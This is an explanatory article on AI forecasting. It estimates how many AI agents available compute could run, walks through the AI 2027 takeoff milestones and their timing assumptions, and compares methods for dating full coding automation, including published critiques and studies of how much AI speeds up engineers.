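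Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million. Epoch AI notes that the world's workforce is about a hundred times larger than its estimate. But the leading AI companies together employ something like 10,000 people, so if all the digital workers could do AI research, they would outnumber the human staff by about 700 to one, though this ratio doesn't measure how much faster research would go.

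### Automated researchers in 2027

Aschenbrenner based his count of 100 million automated researchers on GPU rental prices, token prices and human thinking speed. He assumed that tens of millions of GPUs would exist by 2027, each renting for about $1 an hour, and that a dollar would buy about 33,000 tokens, as it did with GPT-4 at 2024 prices. Thirty million GPUs would then produce around a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 6,000 tokens an hour, so this output would match that of nearly 200 million people working day and night. He set aside half the chips for experiments, which left about 100 million.

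His figure of 100 million depends heavily on the thinking speed he chose. It falls to about 20 million with Epoch AI's 380 words a minute, and to between 600,000 and 6 million with the number of tokens that GPT-5 spent on METR's tasks. Even 600,000 would be a far larger research staff than any AI company has.

He also assumed that a much more capable model would cost no more per token than GPT-4, citing the fact that GPT-4 had launched at about the same price as GPT-3. Davidson assumed instead that each generation has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the data. Training compute then grows a hundredfold per generation, while the compute needed to generate each token grows tenfold. The number of copies therefore grows only tenfold, from 300,000 for GPT-4 to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

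AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects fewer but much faster copies. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its compute, mostly on chips specialized for inference. Each would think at 500 words a second, which the forecast treats as 50 times human speed. A million copies at that speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people, though AI 2027 also projects that each copy will be far more capable than a person.

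Stewart Hunter and Taylor estimated the number of AI workers by several methods for a range of years. One method took the largest training run that Epoch AI considered possible before 2030, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and spread it over 100 days. The chips for such a run deliver 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per second, enough for 23 million workers at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. Most of their estimates fall between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of workers, with more towards the top. They warn that the low end would be like adding the professionals of a medium-sized city to the economy, which would matter but might not transform it.

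They also correct for quality with a factor they call capabilities per token. A model with a factor of 0.001 needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person for the same work, so the number of workers should fall to a thousandth. The formula they print has the factor in the denominator, which would make a clumsier model more numerous. It belongs in the numerator:

number of AI workers = available compute × capabilities per token ÷ compute per human-equivalent stream of tokens

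Like Davidson and Karnofsky, they start from the chips that trained the model, reasoning that rivals will be competing for the rest. This could be too cautious, because a company whose AI can do most remote jobs can use the money it earns to rent more chips. Cold Takes describes how the number of copies could then quickly reach billions.

### More agents per chip

Most of these counts rate a chip by how much arithmetic it can do. But when an agent writes its answer after reading a long document, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. A chip with faster memory, or better links to other chips, can therefore serve many more agents even if it can't do arithmetic much faster.

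Artificial Analysis' *All articles* page describes a June 2026 benchmark that measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow, using replays of real agents' recorded work. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Nvidia's GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 served 1.4, a 41-fold difference that is far larger than the difference in the chips' arithmetic speed.

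*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimated that the capacity of the chips in use to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate as everyone else's, the 7 million digital workers of October 2025 would have become about 32 million a year later. A forecast based only on FLOP would have been 18 million. Both figures assume that a task still takes about as much computing as it did with GPT-5. A newer model might use more tokens per task but also do tasks that GPT-5 couldn't.

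Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research. Half of OpenAI's chip stock at the end of that year was equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, nearly twice the October figure for inference. By Epoch AI's original calculation, that would amount to about 13 million workers.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's AI chips at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. At Milkweed's rate of half an H100-hour per hour of expert work, those chips could do the work of 34 million people working around the clock, or about 140 million full-time employees. This would require every chip to run agents, with none left for training or ordinary chatbot use.

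*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives a newer count based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips companies can make. It doesn't use FLOP or human thinking speeds. Li and Bye calculated how many GB300 equivalents the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 full-time employees, so Li and Bye arrive at 140 to 700 million workers.

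With an efficient open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time people. This model raises the count more than tenfold, but it would fail at some work that the best models can do. Li and Bye count hours worked and do not claim that an hour of an agent's time produces as much as an hour of a person's.

They doubt that anyone will pay for all these agents. If a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If their revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The chips could therefore support more agents than employers want, at least until prices fall. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes the opposite risk, in which agents' demand for compute outgrows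 supply and the best models become more expensive.

Milkweed expected falling prices to let the same chips replace many more workers. The price of a million tokens from a model at GPT-4's level had dropped from about $40 to $0.10 in under two years. Milkweed estimated that if inference keeps getting at least ten times cheaper each year, the chips that could replace 1% of knowledge workers in 2025 could replace 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027. But that price drop is for a model of fixed ability. Employers who want an AI to take over a whole job will need a newer model, which costs more per token and may use many more reasoning tokens.

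### What a headcount leaves out

The 7 million digital workers could not fill 7 million jobs. If GPT-5 could do 60% of the hours in a typical office job, 7 million digital workers could do that share of the work in nearly 12 million jobs, but each job would still need a person for the other 40%.

Failed attempts also take chip time. Milkweed's figures come from tasks that models can complete reliably, and the METR study compared costs for successful runs. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average for each finished task, so the same chips support half as many workers. This estimate also assumes that identifying the failed attempts takes no extra resources.

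A person usually supervises the AI's work. If a manager needs six minutes to check each hour of it, 7 million digital workers would keep 700,000 people busy. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) reserves the term "digital employee" for an agent that can work 40 hours a week by itself. The essay argues that in most current products, the AI spends much of its time waiting for the next instruction. Supervision limits how many agents a company can use, but not necessarily how many the chips could run, because chips that are waiting can serve other users.

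Token counts can also mislead, because agents read far more than they write. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already seen. In one set of AI research tasks that Milkweed cites, an agent read 29 million tokens in an eight-hour run and wrote only about half a million. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would cover 38 million such runs if they were all output, but only about 640,000 if they included everything the agents read. A forecaster therefore has to count the same kind of token when estimating what the chips can process and what each worker uses.

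Finally, a headcount does not show how fast each worker thinks. A million copies at 50 times human speed do the same amount of thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. Either workforce could handle 50 million separate customer complaints. But if each step of a project depends on the one before, extra workers help little, while a single copy at 50 times human speed could do a year's thinking in about a week. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects AI copies to run at 10 to 100 times human speed, but notes that they may be slowed by waiting for the physical world or the software they use.

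## The ladder from superhuman coder to automated AI researcher

Millions of AI workers would speed up AI research only if they could do the research, and forecasters don't expect AI to learn every part of that job at once. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, sets out four milestones, from an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding to one that far outperforms people at everything, and estimates how long it would take to get from each milestone to the next.

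### Two versions of the milestones

The first milestone is the superhuman coder (SC). An AI company with 1,000 human researchers would have one when 5% of its compute could run 30,000 agents, each finishing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. People still decide which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same requirements for number and speed but does the whole job of the best human researcher, including the work that requires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.

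A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the company's median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure these distances as ratios, so if the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's work is worth nine times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to meet a similar standard on every cognitive task, compared with the best and the median professional in the whole field.

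The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, made the first two milestones easier to reach and added one for general work.

| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All coding | SC: 30 agents per human researcher, each 30 times as fast as the best coder, on 5% of compute | Automated Coder (AC): as productive alone as the human coders would be without AI, on 5% of compute |
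| All AI research | SAR: the same numbers and speed, for the best researcher's whole job | SAR: research taste equal to a staff made up of top researchers, on 1% of compute; must also be an AC |
| Far beyond the best researcher | SIAR: twice the gap between median and best, as a ratio | SIAR: twice the gap, in standard deviations |
| General work | none | TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI): able to automate 95% of US remote jobs |
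| Far beyond people at everything | ASI: twice the gap, on every cognitive task | ASI: twice the gap, in 95% of US remote jobs |

An SC means 30 times as many agents working at 30 times the speed, or 900 times the labour, whereas an AC only has to match the staff it replaces. A company should therefore have an AC before it has an SC, so forecast dates for the two are not interchangeable.

The group has since described both of the easier milestones in terms of a choice a company might face. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), a company has an AC once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it has a SAR roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. People could still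 be useful at both milestones, since a mixed team might do better than humans or AI alone. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland expects human coders to remain useful after an AC arrives.

TED-AI comes closest to the automated remote worker. To qualify, a system sent back to the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare would have to be able to take over any 10% of remote jobs at once, using half of the country's AI compute. This standard is very demanding in breadth, but it is more lenient than the drop-in standard in one respect, because a drop-in worker doesn't need three months of preparation.

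The model derives the date for TED-AI from the AI's research abilities, using a conversion that AI Futures Project calls very rough. The date therefore provides little independent evidence about when AI could do ordinary office work.

### Turning human years into months

To forecast how long a step will take, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need to complete it without AI help or additional chips. They then divide by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software research goes with AI help than with humans alone. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI.

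The multiplier includes the time experiments take to run, but it covers only software. In *AI 2027*, better algorithms normally account for about half of AI progress and more compute for the other half, so when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, its overall progress is only about five times as fast as normal.

Lifland explains in the AXRP interview that dividing makes sense because the two numbers refer to the same stage of research. If good ideas are harder to find by then, the estimate for humans already includes that difficulty.

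The multiplier also rises during the step as the AI improves. From SAR to SIAR, the forecast has 19 human-only years and a multiplier that goes from 25 to 250. At a constant 25 the step would take nine months, and at a constant 250 it would take four weeks. If the multiplier rises exponentially with the share of the work completed, the time is:

calendar years = human-only years × (1/starting multiplier − 1/final multiplier) ÷ ln(final multiplier/starting multiplier)

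For this step, that is 19 × (0.04 − 0.004) ÷ 2.303 = 0.297 years, or about 3.6 months. The forecast's median dates for the two milestones are July and November 2027.

The published description is slightly misleading about how the multiplier rises. It refers to interpolation "over time", which a footnote specifies is exponential. If the multiplier grew exponentially with calendar time, the step would take only 2.3 months. The forecast's simulation gives 0.3 years (about 3.6 months), which fits a multiplier that grows with the share of work completed. The same rule reproduces the simulation's result for the last step.

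| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The three medians add up to about nine months, but the forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. The total is longer because each step has a small chance of taking very long, which makes the median of the total larger than the sum of the medians.

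### Where the numbers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland get the 19 years by assuming diminishing returns, with every doubling of accumulated research improving the AI's ability as a researcher by the same factor. They estimate that by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, the field will have accumulated about 10 years of research at its 2025 pace. They guess that reaching a SAR would take people another 5 years, so the total grows by half, from 10 to 15. The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice as wide, so the total has to grow by half two more times, to 22.5 and then to about 34, which takes another 19 years.

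The length of the next step depends heavily on the guess of 5 years. If people needed only one year to get from the median researcher to a SAR, the next step would take them 2.3 years, or about two weeks with AI. If they needed 10, it would take them 60 years, or 11 months with AI. The forecast's range for the guess goes up to 25, at which the next step would take people nearly 400 years, or about six years with AI. (The published interval for the time with AI ends at 56 years, apparently a misprint for 5.6, because the range for the SIAR's arrival ends in 2034.) For the last step, to superintelligence, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 to a million years without AI, though the forecast describes the upper end as probably too high.

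For the step from SC to SAR, they considered what the coding AI might be missing. They gave a 15% chance that it would be missing nothing, a 25% chance that the company would only have to build new training environments (about two years for human engineers), and a 30% chance that those environments would also require much more compute (about five years). They gave the remaining 30% to a scientific obstacle, such as research requiring the AI to learn from very little data when coding does not. They guessed that this would also take about five years, reasoning that AI had overcome many comparable obstacles in the previous decade.

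Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the human-only years are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Researchers have worked with more or less compute and with better and worse colleagues, but nobody has had to improve a superhuman coder without using it.

The multipliers are somewhat better supported. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that writing code would become about 100 times faster and estimated how much a company would gain if it still had to wait for experiments. It could, for example, lend all its chips to its best team for a while, because the chips would no longer sit idle while the team wrote code. It could also have agents check every experiment for bugs before running it. They multiplied their guesses for several such gains, got 5.8, and settled on 5.

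The same method gave 417 for a SAR, which they rejected as too high. They chose 25 instead because two estimates that drew on surveys of researchers were 24 and 26. They acknowledge that a method that gives an implausible answer for one milestone is a weak basis for estimating the other.

The SIAR's multiplier rests largely on answers from eight friends of the forecasters, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best people rather than its median. The median answer was about six times faster, or 3.25 times if only research taste improved. A SIAR is two such jumps above the best researcher, and 3.25 × 3.25 is roughly ten, so the multiplier goes from 25 to 250. This calculation extends a difference among people well beyond the best of them. The forecasters argue that human ability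 shows no sign of levelling off near the top, which makes further gains plausible but doesn't indicate how large they are.

Halving both multipliers for a step doubles the time it takes. The project also consulted professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who thought people would need only 11.5 years to get from SAR to SIAR but expected the step to take a full year with AI. This implies an average multiplier of about 12, while the forecast's own figures imply 64. FutureSearch's forecasters therefore disagreed with the project mainly about how much AI would help.

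### A slower takeoff, then an earlier start

The December 2025 model no longer uses the human-only years. It simulates coding and research taste separately and lets the company's supply of chips grow. Very fast takeoffs in this model usually depend on research taste, because faster coding soon leaves a company waiting for experiments.

Better software makes the AI a better researcher, but each improvement takes more research than the last. With the median settings, a tenfold gain in software efficiency improves research taste enough to raise research effort about 1.8-fold. The next tenfold gain requires accumulated research to grow about 2.1-fold, so research effort doesn't quite keep up. If only research taste improved, each doubling of the multiplier would take about 20% longer than the one before. In the April forecast, each doubling took roughly 30% less time than the one before.

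AI Futures Project still found that the doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave his own median as two years from an AC to superintelligence, with about a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten.

In November 2026 the group moved its dates closer to those in *AI 2027*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a SAR in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down considerably. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. To estimate when the AC will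 arrive, the group also uses trends in coding tasks, engineers' productivity and revenue.

### Which comes first, the coder or the general worker?

In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is a coder that OpenBrain keeps in-house from March 2027. It raises the progress multiplier to 4. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to build training environments for the skills the model still lacks, such as research taste and coordinating large projects. By June, most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute much.

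In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap remote worker that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. OpenBrain is responding to rival companies, which have just released models that approach what it had in January. Companies hire almost no new programmers, and startups promise to disrupt nearly every white-collar profession. Consultants who help businesses integrate AI do very well, which suggests that Agent-3-mini is not quite a drop-in worker. In August the multiplier reaches 25, and in September a new model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human.

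*Situational Awareness* reverses this order. The general remote worker comes first, and AI companies then use millions of copies to do research, although Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't strictly depend on the general worker.

If the general worker has to come before the coder, an AI that fails at ordinary office work is a sign that rapid progress in AI research is still some way off. If the coder comes first, a takeoff could already have begun despite that failure. Everyone else would also get more warning if the general worker came first, because it would show up in hiring and company accounts before it transformed research. OpenBrain, by contrast, uses its coder for four months before the public can hire even a weaker version.

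So far, events fit the coder-first order better. Lifland and colleagues reported the speedup at Anthropic in the same month that all six models fell short in Hong's test, so AI can evidently speed up AI research before it can do a remote job. But helping researchers is well short of replacing them, and the general worker could still arrive before a SAR.

Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's essay on broad automation that research requires such a wide range of abilities that AI might automate it only after general labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the range is wide but expect research to come first, because AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate their own work, can easily get data on it, and need mostly cognitive skills for it. They add that coding has been among the jobs most susceptible to automation. This supports an early superhuman coder more than an early superhuman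 AI researcher, since tests can often check whether code works, while the value of a research idea may take months to become clear.

### Do research skills carry over to other jobs?

One reader of *AI 2027* objected that Agent-3 would more likely be better than OpenBrain's employees but unable to replace almost anyone in other fields. AI abilities are uneven, and a company that trains its models mainly for AI research should expect them to be especially good at it. The *AI 2027* team replied that in remote jobs outside AI research, Agent-3-mini would probably be only as good as the median employee or worse, though still quite capable.

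That is a considerable concession, since the chapter is called "The Cheap Remote Worker". An AI at the level of a median employee could still replace many people at a tenth of Agent-3's price. If it is well below the median, companies might keep their employees and give the AI only some of the work.

The objection matters much less for the forecast of superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that extending an AI's abilities from research to all other cognitive work takes about half as much improvement as going from SAR to SIAR. If it took three times as much as they assume, and every other input stayed at its central value, their formulas imply that people would need about 220 years for the final step instead of 80. With a multiplier that starts at 250, the step would take about four and a half months instead of under two. The difficulty of ordinary office work hardly delays superintelligence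 in this forecast, but only because the AI researchers are so productive by then.

Another critic argued that building better models takes many more skills than the term "AI researcher" suggests, including running enormous computing systems, collecting and cleaning data, hiring people to produce more of it, and testing models for safety. The critic imagined 200 such activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave no help with ten of them, those ten would still take at least 1% of the original time, so progress could be at most 100 times as fast.

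Kokotajlo and Lifland answer a version of this argument by saying that better choices can make up for slow execution. If AI ran experiments no faster but chose ones that were each three times as informative, research could still go three times as fast. Other defenders of the forecast argued that a SAR, by definition, does the best researcher's job 30 times as fast, so it can't be hopeless at anything that would slow the job down. The critic accepted that the dispute was therefore mostly about how long it takes to get from SC to SAR, and thought the forecast's range of 1.5 to 10 human-only years was too short for such a broad set of skills.

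Defining the researcher broadly also affects whether it arrives before the general remote worker. One participant in that discussion thought a SAR would probably have to match people at nearly every basic cognitive skill except vision, including learning new things quickly. Such an AI could also learn most office jobs, so he expected it to arrive at about the same time as a superhuman remote worker that couldn't see. On this view, the coder still comes first, but the AI researcher and the general worker are nearly the same system.

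## Three ways to date full coding automation

Takeoff forecasts start from the date when an AI can do all of an AI company's coding, so an error in that date shifts every later milestone. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have estimated the date from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up engineers, and from AI companies' revenue. Since April 2025 they have moved their estimates by years, first later and then earlier.

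### Extending the time-horizon trend

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour. METR measures this mostly with software tasks. In early 2025 it reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024, though on few data points.

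In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) extended this trend until it reached the horizon each thought a superhuman coder (SC) would need. They started from Claude Sonnet 3.7's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate for the required horizon was 1.5 months. Lifland thought an SC would need a horizon of about six months on real work, which he converted to 10 years on METR's tasks, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

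With a working year of 2,000 hours, it takes about 10 doublings to get from 15 minutes to 1.5 months and about 16 to get to 10 years. At a constant 4.5 months each, Jurkovic's requirement is 45 months away and Lifland's is 73. But each of them gave a probability of 40% or more to a faster curve, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total for *n* doublings is then:

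months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

This gives 29 months for Jurkovic and 37 for Lifland. Their requirements differ by a factor of 80, but on this curve their dates differ by only eight months.

They argued for the faster curve partly because METR's data showed a recent speedup, and partly because they thought that, for people at least, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They added about four months to the date on the curve for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than the public ones. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up the research along the way. Both got a median of 2027.

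### Benchmarks and gaps

Their second method, which they preferred, started from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI about 0.6. They forecast when AI would score 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve, and then estimated how long it would take to get from there to an SC.

Lifland's median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were 18 for handling month-long tasks, 3 for large codebases, and 6 for working without tests or detailed instructions. He added 1.4 months for projects that depend on one another, 1.7 for the specialized work of an AI company, 6.9 for speed and cost, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. These add up to 42.5 months, though AI's help with research would shorten that. The equivalent estimates from FutureSearch's professional forecasters add up to about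 75 months. They estimated 18 months for working without tests or detailed instructions, three times Lifland's figure.

This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After considering factors outside the models, they chose 2030, 2028 and 2033. All three are later than March 2027, when the scenario's fictional company develops its superhuman coder.

### A physicist checks the code

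In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticized the structure and inputs of both methods in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches any horizon within four years, whatever the starting point. A Reddit user had replaced the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035, with the most likely date in mid-2026. Lifland and Jurkovic had also fixed the 10% at a single value, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

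METR's data could not justify choosing that curve over others. titotal fitted two curves to the 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters, and both fit the past about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. Across six readings of the same data, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder (SC) ranged from less than a year away to never.

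The benchmark method's write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used the forecasters' own date ranges for when AI would reach a score of 1.5. When titotal refitted it without assuming a maximum score, the curve levelled off near the scores AI already had. That forecast was hardly credible, since the best tenth of human attempts scored above 1.2, but it showed that the data could not determine the maximum.

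In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project conceded several points, including a coding error, and it paid titotal $500. The error concerned how much AI speeds up research before the SC arrives. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the SC. The code was supposed to interpolate the gain, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway through. Instead it interpolated the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06. titotal had noticed a symptom of this error. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's effect on algorithmic progress was 3–30%.

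Correcting the error moved the median about nine months later. Together, all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median on the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters considered a revision of this size normal for such an uncertain subject, and argued that a flawed model is still better than intuition alone.

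They also defended the faster-than-exponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. METR defines a task's length by how long people need for it, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. A trend with a constant doubling time never reaches an infinite horizon, which is a good reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually. But if that happens only once AI can do tasks that take people decades, it will be too late to affect either forecaster's date.

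### Three years later, then eighteen months earlier

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model that dates the Automated Coder (AC) instead of the SC. Although an AC is easier to reach, the forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. The group attributed this mostly to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and less to new evidence about AI. Lifland's model gave late 2030, and he added more than a year for possible mistakes and data shortages. He gave a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of its arriving after 2085.

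The model still relied on METR's trend, which made its forecast sensitive to whether successive doublings get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that changing just one of the model's 33 parameters, the one that controls this, could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates about 18 months earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. New models had stayed on the fast trend in METR's data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required for an AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change moves the date about six months earlier.

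The table gives the median dates at each stage. AGI here means top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), and the coding milestone is an SC in the first row and an AC in the others.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo, coding | Lifland, coding | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
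| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | October 2027 (from coding uplift alone) | little changed | November 2028 | little changed |

The April 2026 update gives Lifland's previous AC date as early 2032, a few months before the one he published in December.

These shifts are small compared with earlier ones. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020, and then to 2027 by the end of 2022, after he joined OpenAI. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 in January 2024, and then to 2032 at the end of 2024. In November 2023, Kokotajlo gave 2027 as his median for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote.

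The group wrote this history after several newspapers reported that it had postponed its forecast. The newspapers had compared the forecasters' new medians with 2027, which the forecasters had considered the most likely single year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median falls well after its most likely year, so the comparison exaggerated the change.

Kokotajlo and Lifland see much the same evidence, but their AC dates are years apart. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project suggested that, apart from the model's parameters, the biggest reason for the difference was intuition. Recent progress in coding agents feels to Kokotajlo as though it leads to an AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while to Lifland it feels slower.

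### Extrapolating the speedup from AI

By August 2026 the group no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone, because nobody knew what horizon an AC would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to reach a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. An AI could therefore pass even Lifland's ten-year mark on one kind of task, at least at 50% reliability, without being able to replace a coding staff.

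AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate the date, and gave the most weight to one based on coding uplift. This is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. The simple version assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months to an AC = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a target uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. His estimates fall between two sources of evidence that point to quite different dates.

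| Present uplift | Doubling time | Months to 20x | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x, from Anthropic's staff survey | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2x, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x, his rough lower bound | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |

The three-year spread comes mostly from disagreement about how useful AI already is. Raising the target from 20 to 39 would add only one doubling, or five months on Kokotajlo's estimate, while lowering the present uplift from 2 to 1.04 adds 23 months. The formula is also most sensitive to errors when uplift is small. Mistaking an uplift of 1.04 for 1.08 shifts the date by one doubling, as much as mistaking 4 for 7.

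The full model lets the doublings shorten as AI automates more coding and speeds up research. According to a reader who quoted Kokotajlo's forecast page in the comments on AI Futures Project's August update, its uplift method gave a median of October 2027, about seven months before the simple formula's date. The 10th to 90th percentile range was November 2026 to May 2031.

### How much faster are engineers already?

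METR's experiments give the lowest estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

In a later round of the experiment, reported in February 2026, AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the original study and by 4% for new ones (METR 2026). These correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. If uplift is below 1, the gain is negative and the formula gives no date.

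These figures are probably too low. Developers who expected AI to help a lot were less likely to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it. The participants were also open-source developers using tools from late 2025, not AI company engineers using the models of August 2026.

Other methods give higher figures but rely on weaker comparisons. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It treats this as a soft upper limit on their real uplift. People often give an agent work they would never have spent a day on themselves, so finishing it quickly saves less time than it appears to.

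METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speedup of 3x but a smaller increase of 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speedups, reported the smallest increases in value. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiplier of 2.5 in March 2027. The estimated gain above 1x therefore grew from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, but respondents expected it to grow only from 1 to 1.5 in the second, which implies about 20 months. This is much slower growth than Kokotajlo expected, although value and coding speed are different quantities.

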